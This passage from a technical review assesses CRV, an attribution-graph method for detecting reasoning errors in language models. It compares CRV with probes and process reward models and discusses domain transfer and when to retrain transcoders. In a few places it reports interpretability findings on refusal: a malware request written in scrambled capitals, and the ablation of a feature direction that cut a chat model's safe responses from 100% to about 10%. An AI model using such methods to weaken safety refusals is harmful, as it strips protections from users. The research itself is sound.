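| Extra weight for the rarer label | Not reported | Yes |
| AUROC | 56 | 82 |

The reasoning model's chunks give a probe more information. Each chunk contains an attempted answer to the whole problem, often after several calculations, and the model may have already compared that answer with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues could also predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a chunk and 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through.

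How well a probe works also depends on the model. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in CRV, did much worse on MATH than the probe for the reasoning model. They suggest that training a model on long chains of thought strengthens the signal. But their test used the last token of a whole solution, so it does not show how well a good probe would do on Llama's individual steps.

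CRV's probes also seem to have been weaker than they needed to be. Zhao and colleagues tried activations from 32 layers and kept whichever worked best on a small set of validation steps. For both Boolean problems and GSM8K, the best was layer 0, which holds the token vectors before the model has done any computation. The average of these vectors reflects which words and numbers are in a step but not their order or context. Later layers probably contain something more useful, particularly since CRV derives its measurements from what happens in those layers.

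Even a probe that saw only the words should probably have scored higher on GSM8K, where it could learn that introductory phrases are never incorrect. Errors may have been too rare for the probes to learn much, especially in the Boolean dataset. Zhao and colleagues say they searched a range of settings similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, but the settings they list do not include extra weight for the rarer label. They also tried using a step's last token instead of the average, and the results were slightly worse.

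### Stronger probes and process reward models

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2025) is the most direct test of what a better probe can do. Before averaging, its probe passes the activations for each token through a small transformer, which can combine information from different tokens. It then averages the results over the step and predicts whether the step is correct. One version uses the model's activations from every layer, while another uses only attention weights and the logits of the most likely tokens.

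They trained it on about 32,000 solutions to maths problems and gave extra weight to the rarer label. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, labelled the steps for some versions, and the model under study labelled its own steps for others. Labelling cost about $200, and training took four hours on one GPU.

Ni and colleagues compared their probes with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to read a solution and score each step. These models are black-box methods, but they can use what they have learned about mathematics. Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with any process reward model.

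On GSM8K steps from Qwen3-8B, the best probe had an AUPR of 67.3 and the best process reward model had 70.2. Random guessing would give 6.1. CRV had an AUPR of 14.3 on GSM8K, at a similar error rate.

| | CRV | Best probe on GSM8K | Best process reward model on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR on GSM8K | 14.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| Share of steps incorrect | 6.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Size | 34 billion weights in the transcoders | Under 10 million | About 7 billion |
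| Training | About 4,600 GPU-hours for the transcoders (estimated) | 4 GPU-hours | 860,000 labelled solutions |
| Operations to check a step after 200 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Under about 4 × 10⁹ | About 2.8 × 10¹² |

The last row assumes two operations per weight per token for the probe and the process reward model. On that basis, CRV needs about 400 times as many operations as the process reward model and over 250,000 times as many as the probe.

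The AUPR figures come from different models and different labels, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better the probe is. Ni and colleagues' steps seem to have been somewhat easier to judge, since the probability of the most likely token, which both teams tested, had an AUPR of 10.6 on those steps and 7.99 on CRV's. The comparison would also favour the probe if its test included steps that follow an earlier error, which Zhao and colleagues removed from theirs. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

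Process reward models had a small advantage in mathematics, which they were trained on. Across three maths datasets, the best one averaged an AUPR of 51.4, compared with 49.8 for the best probe. The probe did better on planning and general knowledge, with 66.7 against 59.5.

More recent work also gives reasons for caution about probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied whole solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their probe predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 81 for both models. But a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model checked its work, scored 78 and 77. The probe's lead was smaller than the five points they had decided beforehand to require as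 evidence that a probe uses information from the activations.

No single probe was more accurate at finding the step where a solution became unrecoverable than a rule based only on the solution's length. This is another reason to compare CRV with a length-based rule.

The same researchers found one task on which transcoder features helped. Their classifier predicted from an incorrect solution whether the model had almost no chance of solving the problem from the start or lost its chance partway through. With transcoder activations from six layers, it beat the best method that used no activations by 5.5 points for the larger model and 4.9 for the smaller. Ordinary activations from the same layers did less well. The classifier needs trained transcoders but no attribution graphs, so it avoids the computation that tracing requires. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that part of the gain came from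 having 40 to 64 times as many numbers to learn from, and they did not compare against random features.

Zhao and colleagues call CRV a scientific instrument. They do not intend it for production or present it as a competitor to these methods on efficiency. They want to help developers understand why a model fails, which a process reward model cannot do by scoring text.

This answers the objection about cost, but not the one about evidence. Zhao and colleagues also say that CRV gives insights other methods cannot, and they present its higher accuracy as support for studying the graphs. For detecting errors, they have shown only that the graphs contain more information than simple scores and two weak probes could extract. They have released their labelled steps, so other researchers could use the same data to train a probe like the one in *ReProbe* and a detector that uses only length. If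 CRV still did better, the case for tracing would be much stronger.

### An extension to computer code

No independent team seems to have repeated the CRV experiments. The closest follow-up, *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao et al., 2026), applies the method to computer programs. It is not fully independent, because Zhao appears to be the CRV paper's first author.

In a study of generated code, Gemma 2 2B wrote short programs in Python, Java and C++, and each line counted as a step. The study used public transcoders, the same tracing library as CRV and nearly the same measurements. The detector's AUROC was 79.89 for Python, 72.21 for C++ and 68.06 for Java. The best competing methods scored 51.42, 59.07 and 57.52 respectively, but none of them was a trained probe. False alarms were again common. Catching 95% of the incorrect Python lines would mean flagging 77.84% of the correct ones.

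The labelling method makes these results hard to interpret. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each line and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as incorrect too. In a program with such a violation, nearly all the incorrect lines therefore come after the correct ones. A detector could do well by recognising graphs from longer texts, and its measurements again include the number of active features. This might also help explain why the AUROC for Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs got longer, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the method handles complexity well.

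They also corrected a bug by switching off a feature that they interpret as a preference for greedy matching. In a binary search, the model had written "high = mid", which can make the program loop forever. With the feature off, it wrote "high = mid - 1". They mention other successes from amplifying features but give no success rate, so the causal evidence has the same limits as in the original study.

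## Whether an error detector trained in one domain works in another

Using CRV in a new domain may require new labelled steps, a new error detector and new transcoders. The transcoders take by far the most computation to replace, so a user would want to know how well CRV works with new labels and a new detector but the original transcoders. Zhao and colleagues kept the transcoders fixed when they tested transfer, training a detector on graphs from one dataset and using it to score graphs from another.

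### Moving the detector

The table gives the AUROC for each combination. The last column has the best result from a method that needs no training.

| Tested on | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three | Best training-free baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 61.58 | 45.77 | 65.18 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 69.59 | 92.47 | 55.11 | 90.51 | 76.45 |
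| GSM8K | 44.37 | 57.04 | 70.17 | 70.62 | 62.55 |

Five of the six transferred detectors did worse than the baseline, which is the best of eight training-free scores in each domain. The exception was the arithmetic detector applied to Boolean problems, which beat the baseline by less than three points. This comparison puts CRV at a slight disadvantage, because nobody could know in advance which training-free score would do best in a new domain. Energy was the best on arithmetic and GSM8K but scored only 51.08 on Boolean problems. If a user had used the probability of the most likely token in every domain, three of the six transferred detectors would have beaten it.

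Two of the scores are below 50, so the detector usually gave a correct step a higher error score than an incorrect one. Reversing its ranking would have worked better, turning 45.77 into 54.23, for example. Small deviations from 50 can also occur by chance. For a detector that guesses at random, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly √(1/(12*n*)), where *n* is the number of incorrect steps in the test and correct steps are far more numerous. With about 50 Boolean errors, that is 4 points, so 45.77 is compatible with guessing. The Boolean detector's 44.37 on GSM8K is harder to attribute to chance, because that test had at least 100 errors and a standard error below 3 points.

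A real reversal is possible if high values of the same measurement indicate errors in one domain and correct reasoning in another. Of the two mistakes that Zhao and colleagues corrected, one came with an unusually active multiplication feature and the other with too little multiplication activity. If the first kind were common in the training domain and the second kind in the new domain, a detector that had learned to treat high activation as a sign of error would be wrong more often than right there.

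### One detector for several domains

A detector trained on all three datasets together nearly matched the specialist detectors on arithmetic and GSM8K, but scored almost 11 points lower on Boolean problems. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few Boolean errors.

The drop in performance may come from how the trees are split among the domains. Each new tree is chosen to reduce the total training loss the most, and arithmetic errors make up about 70% of the errors in the combined data, while Boolean errors make up only about 9%. Zhao and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library, which allow 100 small trees, so the combined detector had as many trees for three domains as each specialist had for one. More trees, or extra weight for Boolean errors, might recover some of the lost performance.

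The combined result shows that one detector can cover several domains if it is trained on labels from all of them, but not whether it would work in a domain missing from its training data. A tree can split the steps by a measurement that differs between the datasets, such as the number of active features, and then apply a separate rule to each group. The classifier would then amount to three domain-specific detectors. Training on two datasets and scoring the third would test transfer better, but the paper does not report this experiment.

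### A kind of error or a kind of text?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures in different domains have different computational patterns. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in text length and format, error rate, and the number of errors available to train a detector.

Differences in text length are a serious problem for this type of detector because a decision tree compares each measurement with a fixed threshold. Suppose the text up to the end of a step averages 150 tokens in one dataset and 300 in another, giving graphs with about 0.6 million and 1.2 million active features. A threshold of 0.6 million might separate risky steps from safe ones in the first dataset, but nearly every step in the second would be above it, so the detector would fail there even if errors had the same cause in both.

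One remedy would be to rescale every measurement within its own domain. For a word problem, the trees would then use the graph's size relative to other word-problem graphs instead of its absolute size. This needs graphs from the new domain but no labels. Zhao and colleagues suggest domain adaptation, the general name for such methods, as future work.

Format could also affect transfer. The prompts for Boolean and arithmetic problems are identical except for the name of the task, and in the published examples Llama starts both kinds of solution with almost the same sentence about the order of operations. GSM8K has a different prompt and is written in ordinary prose. The best transfers were between Boolean and arithmetic problems, which their similar format could explain. But these problems also share nested brackets, so a common mechanism could explain the result too.

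Computer code offers a cleaner comparison. In their study of generated programs, He and colleagues used the same tasks for all three programming languages, so the underlying logic stayed roughly constant while the syntax changed. They also tested transfer between languages:

| Tested on | Trained on Python | Trained on Java | Trained on C++ | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.89 | 55.42 | 53.18 | 51.42 |
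| Java | 62.15 | 68.06 | 58.74 | 57.52 |
| C++ | 57.10 | 59.33 | 72.21 | 59.07 |

He et al. call this robust generalization because every transferred detector beat the baseline that uses the probability of the most likely token. Five of the six also beat the best baseline, but four of those five did so by four points or less. On average, a transferred detector kept only about a third of the specialist's advantage over chance, even though only the programming language had changed. Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence that two domains have different mechanisms of error, because it also occurs when the tasks are the same. The detector may also rely on length because of this study's labelling rule, and length changes with the language, since the same program usually takes more text in Java than in Python.

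Different error rates cannot directly explain the low AUROCs, since AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are. Transfer was also poor on code, even though error rates there varied proportionally much less, from 18% to 38% of lines, compared with 0.2% to 6.6% in CRV. Error rates still matter for choosing a threshold. A user who set a threshold to give a tolerable number of false alarms on word problems would have to choose a new one for arithmetic, which takes some labels even if the detector transfers.

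The shortage of errors does not match the pattern of transfer results either. The Boolean dataset has roughly 250 incorrect steps, of which about 200 were available for training, yet the Boolean detector scored 69.59 on arithmetic, the best transfer result in the CRV experiments. The arithmetic detector trained on about 1,500 errors and scored only 57.04 on GSM8K. Among the programming languages, Python had the fewest incorrect lines, about 270, and its detector transferred best. Having so few errors makes the Boolean figures imprecise and probably lowers them, but more labels from one domain might do little to improve detection in another.

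The existing experiments cannot fully separate the two remaining explanations, text and mechanism. A direct test would be to write the same arithmetic problems both as expressions and as word problems, and check whether a detector trained on one form works on the other.

### Transfer in related methods

Simple probes also transfer only in part. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained linear probes on 25 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They copied the activations from one token of a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. The probe had to predict from these activations whether that answer would be right, not whether a reasoning step was correct.

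For Llama, the average AUROC was 84 on the task a probe was trained on, 71 on other tasks of the same type and 65 on tasks of a different type. A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the drop, since the researchers could label every token of a chain without human help. With both models, 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks scored above chance. Transfer between arithmetic and the other types averaged only 55 to 63, compared with 62 to 75 among those other types. Some information about success therefore seems common to many tasks, but less of it carries over to or from arithmetic.

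Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, found a similar divide with attribution graphs. They used the transcoders released with CRV to detect chains of thought that misrepresent how the model reached its answer, rather than errors. They measured transfer by dividing the F1 of a detector trained in another domain by the F1 of one trained in the target domain. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that the detector catches. The ratio was 1.036 from biology to logic questions and 0.905 from factual to logic questions, but most ratios involving algebra problems were below 0.5.

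High ratios can overstate how well a detector transfers, because a detector can get a fair F1 by flagging almost everything. On the logic questions, one of the simpler methods Shen and colleagues tested was right only 35.2% of the time, yet its F1 was 80% of their own detector's. An AUROC for each pair of domains would be more informative.

The most encouraging evidence for a general pattern comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of questions that require facts from several passages. For each dataset, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the answers. They combined the features on each token, so each node represents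 a token rather than a single feature.

In all three datasets, graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated on a single node. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect ones relied more on the early layers. Graphs from Qwen3 8B showed similar differences in shape.

This does not contradict the CRV results, because Guo and colleagues did not test transfer. They trained and tested a separate detector on each dataset, using 500 graphs for training and 500 for testing. On average, the detectors' accuracy was 11.53% higher than the model's accuracy in judging its own answers. The three datasets are also much more alike than Boolean logic and word problems, and would probably count as one domain in the CRV experiments.

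A detector may fail on a new dataset even if correct and incorrect answers differ in the same direction as before. For example, if the longest path averages 20 arrows for correct answers and 15 for incorrect ones in one dataset, but 12 and 8 in another, a detector with a threshold of 17 would reject nearly every answer in the second. Guo and colleagues could check this by testing each of their detectors on the other two datasets. Matching the answers by length would also help, because longer answers give a graph more tokens, which can change its paths and connections.

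Some of their findings could not apply to arithmetic, where there are no retrieved passages to mislead the model. When they mixed helpful passages with distracting ones, incorrect answers drew less on the model's processing of the question and more on text that matched the passages. In the lower layers, they then strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the passages, and in the higher layers they strengthened the link between question and answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. They seem to have found the pattern and tested the change on the same 667 questions, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. But the result supports the idea that some errors have causes specific to their domain.

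### The cost of new labels

If a detector doesn't transfer, the user has to train another. Getting the labels is harder than the computation, which is small once the transcoders are in place. Tracing 7,600 steps at the earlier estimate of 2 seconds each would take about 4 GPU-hours, and fitting the trees to 55 numbers per step is quick.

The labelled steps should come from the model under study, because the detector has to learn what that model's computation looks like when it makes a mistake. One could run Llama over another model's solutions, such as those in PRM800K, and build graphs from them, but these would show how Llama processes another model's mistake, in a step Llama might never have written. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider such datasets incompatible with CRV. The difference may be smaller than they assume, since CRV's graphs trace the token after the step, when the mistake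 is already part of the text. This is worth testing because a large body of human labels could become usable.

Errors are rare, so a user must label many steps to find enough of them. The table shows the labeling needed to collect 500 errors at each of CRV's error rates, assuming a person takes one minute per step and wrongly marks 1% of correct steps as errors.

| Share of steps incorrect | Steps to label | Hours of work | Correct steps marked as errors |
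|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (GSM8K) | 7,600 | 130 | 70 |
| 1.2% (arithmetic) | 42,000 | 700 | 410 |
| 0.2% (Boolean) | 250,000 | 4,200 | 2,500 |

At the lowest rate, five out of six steps marked as errors would be correct. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this problem on the generated datasets by requiring a program and a language model to agree. No such program exists for law or medicine, and the estimate of a minute per step is probably too low there. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human annotation is expensive and hard to scale in areas that need experts.

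The four human annotators also disagreed with each other in the check on about 700 steps. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between the humans and the language model, it was 0.26. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, but most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier error. Such a step can be valid in itself but rest on a wrong number. Zhao and colleagues therefore dropped every step after the first error, which leaves at most one incorrect step per solution.

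If a program can check final answers, a user can label each step by having the model continue from it many times and recording how often the continuations reach the right answer. Subhnil and colleagues trained some of their probes on such rates. For a ten-step solution with 16 continuations per step, the model would write as much text as about 72 full solutions. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the amount of text, and *P2S* (2026) describes the computation such methods need as prohibitive. The rates also don't directly measure whether a step is correct, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

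A language model can still act as judge where nothing can check the answer. However, the judge used for CRV was given the correct answer to every problem, which it would not have in such a domain. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a judge without step labels or known answers. The method inserts markers of correctness between the steps of a solution and uses the probabilities that a language model gives to these markers to locate the first error. The resulting judge was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding that step than a language model asked directly.

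Such a judge could label steps for CRV, but it could also check new steps itself, without tracing. A detector trained on its labels would learn to reproduce its judgments, including the mistaken ones. The only reason to train such a detector would be to learn something from the graphs about why the model went wrong.

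## Whether transcoders must be retrained for new domains and fine-tuned models

New labels and a new error detector are enough for a new domain only if the transcoders still reproduce what the model's MLPs compute there. Transcoders may do this poorly on text unlike the examples they were trained on. The same can happen after a developer fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a smaller dataset, for instance to turn a base model that only continues text into a chatbot. Most of the evidence concerns sparse autoencoders and may not fully apply to transcoders.

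### How a dictionary fails on unfamiliar text

An autoencoder or transcoder learns a fixed number of features, which together are called its dictionary. Training assigns them to patterns that are common in the training text, so a rarer concept may get no feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

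When a transcoder lacks features for its input, error nodes make up more of the attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters and random capitals, such as "TAhT SEaRChEs" for "that searches". Nearly all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so the researchers could see refusal features at the end of the prompt but could not trace what in the request had activated them.

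Features can also be active in the new domain but mean something different there. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines features that indicate whether a question can be answered and reports that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets. This failure is harder to notice because the reconstruction error may be normal even though the labels people use to read the graph are no longer accurate.

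In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how increasingly unfamiliar text affects language models and their autoencoders. They trained a small model and its autoencoders on children's stories without typos, then added typos to the stories. With one typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Typos in 5% of the words cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features were again active in an autoencoder for one of its layers. Unfamiliar text can therefore disturb the model as well as the autoencoder, and retraining the autoencoder would not fix the model.

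CRV's transcoders would react differently to typos because they cap the number of active features, so that number could rise only a little. Unfamiliar text would instead have to produce larger errors or activate unusual features. Suresh and colleagues avoided autoencoders with this kind of cap because their method relies on the number of active features.

Familiar concepts can also cause problems when they appear in new combinations, which matters for reasoning because a new problem often combines known operations in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial data whose true concepts were known. In a simple version with three concepts, the training data contains the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Autoencoders recovered the concepts poorly when the withheld combinations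 appeared.

The main cause was that the decoder columns pointed in the wrong directions. The researchers replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of columns separately for each input. This barely helped with the autoencoders' own columns, but with the true columns, a classifier using the results was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations. Giving the autoencoders more examples of the old combinations did not solve the problem, which suggests that retraining a dictionary requires text with the new combinations, not just more text.

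These results come from artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested two real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and learns its decoder in the same way, so it could well share the weakness, but no one has tested this.

### Training on a single domain

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from medicine. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The autoencoders read the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and had between 16,384 and about a million features. The researchers compared them with Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on general text.

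On medical text, the specialised autoencoders explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than general ones with similar numbers of active features. The specialised autoencoders learned features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, while the general ones had features for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". A simple linear formula could predict much of the general autoencoders' error from the activations, which suggests that the error contained concepts they could have learned but lacked the features to represent.

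Some of the gain may come from the format rather than the subject. About 94% of the examples are from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform layout. They also scored the features' interpretability on the same collection they had trained on. A fairer test would use doctors' notes or a model's own reasoning about a patient. They did not compare their autoencoders with general ones trained further on medical text, a natural alternative for someone who already has a general autoencoder.

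The study did not include transcoders. The argument about limited features should apply to them, since they also have a fixed number of features, but the gain could be larger or smaller. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes transcoders trained only on heart-cell data, for a language model that identifies cell types. They reproduced a significant part of the MLPs' computation, but there were no general-purpose transcoders to compare them with.

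### CRV's test with chat data

Zhao and colleagues used one set of transcoders, trained on general web text, in all three domains, and it was good enough for the error detector in each. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains, because web text contains plenty of code, arithmetic and school exercises.

They also tried training the transcoders for one more pass on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots:

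| Dataset | AUROC, web text only | AUROC, with chat data | AUPR, web text only | AUPR, with chat data | FPR@95, web text only | FPR@95, with chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 76.04 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 79.17 | 66.82 |
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 91.39 | 28.92 | 28.44 | 37.09 | 38.47 |
| GSM8K | 70.17 | 72.01 | 14.3 | 15.40 | 79.61 | 83.27 |

The chat data gave no consistent gain, and all three changes in AUROC could be due to chance. The largest change in the table is the drop in false positives on Boolean problems. But the Boolean test contained only about 50 errors, so the threshold for catching 95% of them depends on the two or three that scored lowest.

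Zhao and colleagues describe this result as consistent with earlier findings that autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its chat version. But their experiment changed only the training text, not the model, because both sets of transcoders imitate the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already a chat model. The extra text was general conversation, and further training on arithmetic or word problems might have helped more.

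The detector can work with unfaithful graphs, so an unchanged AUROC does not show that the chat data left the graphs' explanations unchanged. CRV's measurements include the total and average influence of the error nodes, so the detector could learn to treat a transcoder's failure as a sign of a mistake. The paper gives no reconstruction errors that would help settle this.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

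Early evidence on fine-tuning was encouraging. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of base models and used them on the chat versions. For Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, replacing the chat model's activations with the base autoencoder's reconstructions harmed its predictions barely more than using an autoencoder trained on the chat model.

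There were two exceptions. The autoencoders failed on a few tokens with unusually large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. These made up less than 1% of tokens, but the errors spread to later computations. For Mistral-7B, the researchers fixed this by training the base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens, after which it did about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million. The autoencoders also failed to transfer to the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during fine-tuning.

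The same team soon found a serious failure in autoencoders that performed well on average. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that autoencoders trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features. Training on conversations instead of web text solved the problem. Both kinds of autoencoder were trained on activations from the same chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, so the difference came from the text.

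Later work on Gemma had similar results. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes further training of the Gemma Scope autoencoders on conversations. Their effect on the model's predictions was about the same before and after this training, but the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, have since tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They found that changing the text mattered more than changing the model, at least for ordinary chat training. Switching from web text to conversations raised the base autoencoders' unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. The Qwen models showed very little loss, which the researchers attribute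 to conversations in their original training data.

They also found that the same features can be active in different places after fine-tuning. On the 13–17% of tokens where the two versions of a model had clearly different activations, only 10–50% of the features active in either version were active in both. Of the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in each version of Gemma 2 2B, only five were the same. When the researchers removed a direction built from the chat model's features, the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. With the base model's features, it fell only to about 70%.

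Fine-tuning, in their view, mostly reuses existing concepts, which would explain why dictionaries trained before fine-tuning still reconstruct the new activations well. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reuses a dictionary in this way, applying an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to later versions of the model. But labels written for the base model may be wrong for the chat model, so researchers should check them on the chat model's own text.

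These fine-tuning results are all for autoencoders, and transcoders may transfer less well. If fine-tuning changes an MLP's weights but not its input, the output for that input moves from *y* to *y*′. An autoencoder that reads the input is unaffected, but a transcoder still predicts something close to *y*, which adds an error of about *y*′ − *y*. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind adapted every set of transcoders to the chat models. Training a model for long reasoning can change it much more. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that one such model and its base version had different most likely next tokens 39.2% of the time, which sparse adapters reduced to 9–14%.

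### What each option costs

A user whose transcoders perform poorly can train them further, train a small dictionary for the new domain or retrain from scratch. The table shows estimated training compute for a set of per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, based on the earlier rule of six operations per weight per token and GPUs running at half their peak speed. It excludes the compute needed to run Llama itself.

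| Option | Training tokens | GPU-hours (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the transcoders | None | 0 |
| Further training, as for Mistral-7B | 5 million | 0.6 |
| Domain dictionary, 16,384 features per layer | 50 million | 0.7 |
| Domain dictionary, 131,072 features per layer | 50 million | 6 |
| Full retraining, as for CRV | 40 billion | 4,600 |

The estimates in the middle rows are optimistic because they are based on amounts of text that were enough for an autoencoder at a single layer, and transcoders at all 32 layers may need more. Even if they needed a hundred times as much, further training would take about 60 GPU-hours, little more than 1% of the GPU-hours needed to train them from scratch.

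Redoing the work that depends on the transcoders is likely to take more time and compute than adapting them. New features produce new graphs, so the old error detector may no longer fit and the old feature labels need checking. Tracing CRV's arithmetic dataset again would take an estimated 95 GPU-hours, far more than a short period of further training. A user could avoid redoing this work for the old domains by keeping the original transcoders for them and using the adapted set only in the new domain.

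A small domain dictionary may also fail when a chain of thought leaves the domain, for example when a medical answer includes a long calculation. If it has many features and very narrow training data, it might learn niche combinations instead of general concepts, according to a reply to a reader in a discussion of the refusal experiment. That was only a guess, but it is a reason to try training a general dictionary further first.

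The training goal matters as well as the text. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) used the last 25 million training tokens to teach autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This reduced the damage that the reconstructions did to the predictions by 20–50%. However, when researchers at several organisations tried something similar with GPT-2 transcoders, the predictions improved but the graphs' replacement scores got slightly worse. Anyone adapting transcoders for CRV should therefore check the graphs as well as the model's predictions.

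### A test for choosing between them

The choice can rest on two measurements that take much less work than labelling thousands of steps and don't require knowing which steps are correct.

The first is the share of the MLPs' output that the transcoders fail to explain. The user has the model solve a few hundred problems from the new domain, then calculates for each layer:

unexplained share = Σ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / Σ‖*y* − *ȳ*‖²

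Here *y* is the MLP's output on a token, *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction and *ȳ* is the average output. The sums are over all tokens. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

The result needs a baseline because normal values vary widely. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the unexplained share for official autoencoders was 0.267 on Gemma 2 but only 0.011 on Gemma 3 1B. Setting half of the Gemma 3 model's weights to zero with a pruning method called Wanda raised the share to 0.024, and the paper concluded that the old autoencoder was still usable. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 0.077 and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. For CRV, a suitable baseline would be the same transcoders' scores on web text and on a domain where the graphs have already proved useful.

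The unexplained share can be low on average but high on the tokens that matter most to the reasoning. Suppose it is 0.20 on web text and 0.22 on legal reasoning overall, but 0.60 on references to clauses and subsections. Many legal arguments depend on those references. The user should therefore also calculate the share separately for the kinds of token the reasoning depends on.

The energy score that Suresh and colleagues developed could help find individual texts that are unfamiliar. For an autoencoder it is:

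energy = error / *s* + Σ *zᵢ* log((1 − *pᵢ*) / *pᵢ*)

The error is the squared reconstruction error, and *s* is its median on the training data. For each active feature, *zᵢ* is its activation and *pᵢ* is the fraction of training examples on which it was active. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one that was active once in 1,000 examples adds about 6.9 times its activation. Typos in half the words of the children's stories raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. The second term could also work with CRV's transcoders, because it detects rare features even when the number of active features is capped, but Suresh and colleagues did not test that.

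The second measurement is the share of influence that leads back to error nodes, which is one minus the replacement score. It shows whether reconstruction errors affect the predictions being traced. A hundred graphs are probably enough for a first look and would take a few minutes of GPU time at the earlier estimate of 2 seconds each. A share of about half may be normal for a model of this size, so the warning sign is a share clearly higher than in a familiar domain. The texts in the two domains should have similar lengths, because path length also affects the score.

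If both measurements stay close to their usual values, the user can keep the transcoders and spend the money on labels. If the unexplained share rises but the error-node share does not, the transcoders are probably failing on tokens that matter little, and reusing them is still reasonable. If both rise, the natural next step is to train the transcoders on a few million more tokens of the model's own text from the domain, then repeat the measurements on text held back from training. A domain dictionary or full retraining makes sense only if that fails. No published threshold seems to exist for any of these decisions, so the user has to decide how large an increase is acceptable.

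Neither number measures whether features have changed meaning. To check, researchers can read the passages from the new domain that activate each of the 20 or so most influential features in the new graphs. Features whose old labels no longer fit need new ones, even if the transcoders need no more training.

### Other model sizes and families

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on only one 8-billion-parameter model and left open whether the patterns they found would appear in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

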